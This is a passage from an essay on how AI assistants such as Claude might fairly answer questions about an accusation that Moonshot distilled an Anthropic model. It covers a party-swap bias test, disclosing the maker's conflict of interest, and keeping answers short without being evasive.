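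The assistant should leave Huang's December testimony out of all these answers, because the user asked about copying. If the user asked "Did Moonshot use banned chips?", the assistant should include the testimony and warn that he wasn't testifying about Moonshot.

### Swapping the parties

One way to check an answer for bias is to swap the accuser and the accused, keep the evidence the same and see whether the answer still seems fair. An assistant that changed "said" to "claimed" for a Chinese official, for example, would fail this check.

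The Chinese ministry's statement of 27 July provides a real example, since it accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models. An answer that follows the same procedure might read:

> China's commerce ministry said on 27 July that many US companies have distilled Chinese AI models. It named no companies and published no evidence. There is at least one public example, since the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate training data. That doesn't show that many companies do this or that any did it secretly. (27 July 2026)

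This answer treats the ministry as the earlier ones treat Kratsios, by naming the accuser, using the same verb, saying what the accuser showed and adding evidence from elsewhere. It differs in places because Moonshot lets people download K2.5, whereas Anthropic sells access to Claude and bars Chinese companies from using it. The ministry also didn't allege that the American companies had hidden anything.

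A complete test has to swap the background as well as the names. Suppose a Chinese minister accused Anthropic of secretly distilling K3 to build its next model. An assistant might reasonably find this less plausible than the accusation against Moonshot, because nobody has reported thousands of fake Anthropic accounts. The tester should therefore add to the prompt that Moonshot had reported such accounts five months earlier, with similar figures. If the assistant still believed Anthropic more readily than it had Moonshot, the tester would have found a speaker effect that the evidence in the prompt doesn't explain.

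Testers should run each version many times. They could then hide the names and ask people to mark which answers sound more doubtful of the accuser. Reading two answers side by side is enough to catch the most obvious differences, such as a denial that appears in only one answer.

The swap test can't catch an assistant that treats everyone equally badly. The credulous answer above would pass if the assistant endorsed Chinese accusations just as readily, so the test has to be used along with the procedure.

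### What should Claude disclose?

Claude has a problem that most assistants don't, because its maker is the alleged victim. A user might suspect Claude of siding with Anthropic. Another might assume that Claude has inside knowledge of whether Moonshot copied it. Claude could deal with both at the start of its answer:

> Anthropic, which made me, is the alleged victim and has publicly supported the accusation. I can't see its account records, so I'm relying on what has been published.

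Claude ordinarily can't look up who has used it, and it can't detect whether another company is training a model on its answers. It also shouldn't offer its impression that K3 "sounds like Claude" as evidence, since a user could mistake this for expert identification. If the user asks who would benefit from sanctions on Moonshot, Claude should include Anthropic and give the two prices.

Disclosing a conflict of interest won't by itself make the answer fair. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't have to, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. The advisers were human, so Claude might behave differently, but the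 result is a good reason to keep checking the rest of the answer.

Claude could also overcorrect by playing down the February accusation or accepting the 1 July date to seem independent of Anthropic, which would misinform its user just as much. Testers can look for either error by giving Claude the same case with an invented company in Anthropic's place. Claude should then omit the disclosure but assess the evidence the same way.

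Asking a different assistant gives the user a useful comparison, but not necessarily a neutral one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models, so it has a similar interest, while Moonshot, which makes Kimi, has the opposite one. Each assistant should disclose its maker's part in the dispute.

Some products run on Claude under another name, and Anthropic lets businesses keep their supplier confidential. Claude then can't make the full disclosure without revealing the supplier. It could warn the user that the service may run on a model from a company involved in the dispute, without naming the company. A business that forbids even this would be better off having the assistant decline the question and point to news reports.

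### Are such answers too long or evasive?

Many people who ask whether Moonshot copied Fable want one sentence, and the sample answer for 22 July has two paragraphs. Most of the procedure concerns what the assistant looks up, though, so it can do the same work and write much less:

> Unproven: a White House adviser says so, but as of 22 July he has published no evidence, and China denies it.

This short answer leaves out the timing, the interests involved and the February accusation, which the user can ask about. It keeps the accuser, the lack of published evidence, the denial and the date. Those should be the last details to cut, because without them readers could think the accusation had been proven or not notice that the answer was out of date. The longer answers also begin with "unproven" or its equivalent, so someone who reads only the first sentence isn't misled.

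The charge of evasion is more serious. An assistant that called everything "unproven" would be as unhelpful as a politician who says "it's complicated", usually to hide an opinion. The sample answers avoid this by taking a position wherever the evidence allows one. The positions are that Moonshot may have used some of Fable's outputs and that Fable probably doesn't account for most of K3's ability. A reader could disagree with either, or learn later that it was wrong.

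Users who can't wait for Anthropic's logs can often make their decision without them. A company that is considering K3 for its products needs to know that Bessent has threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Axios notes that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. The government can list a company without proving its case in court, so the customer is at risk even if the accusation is false. An assistant can tell the customer this on the first day and suggest keeping a second model ready.
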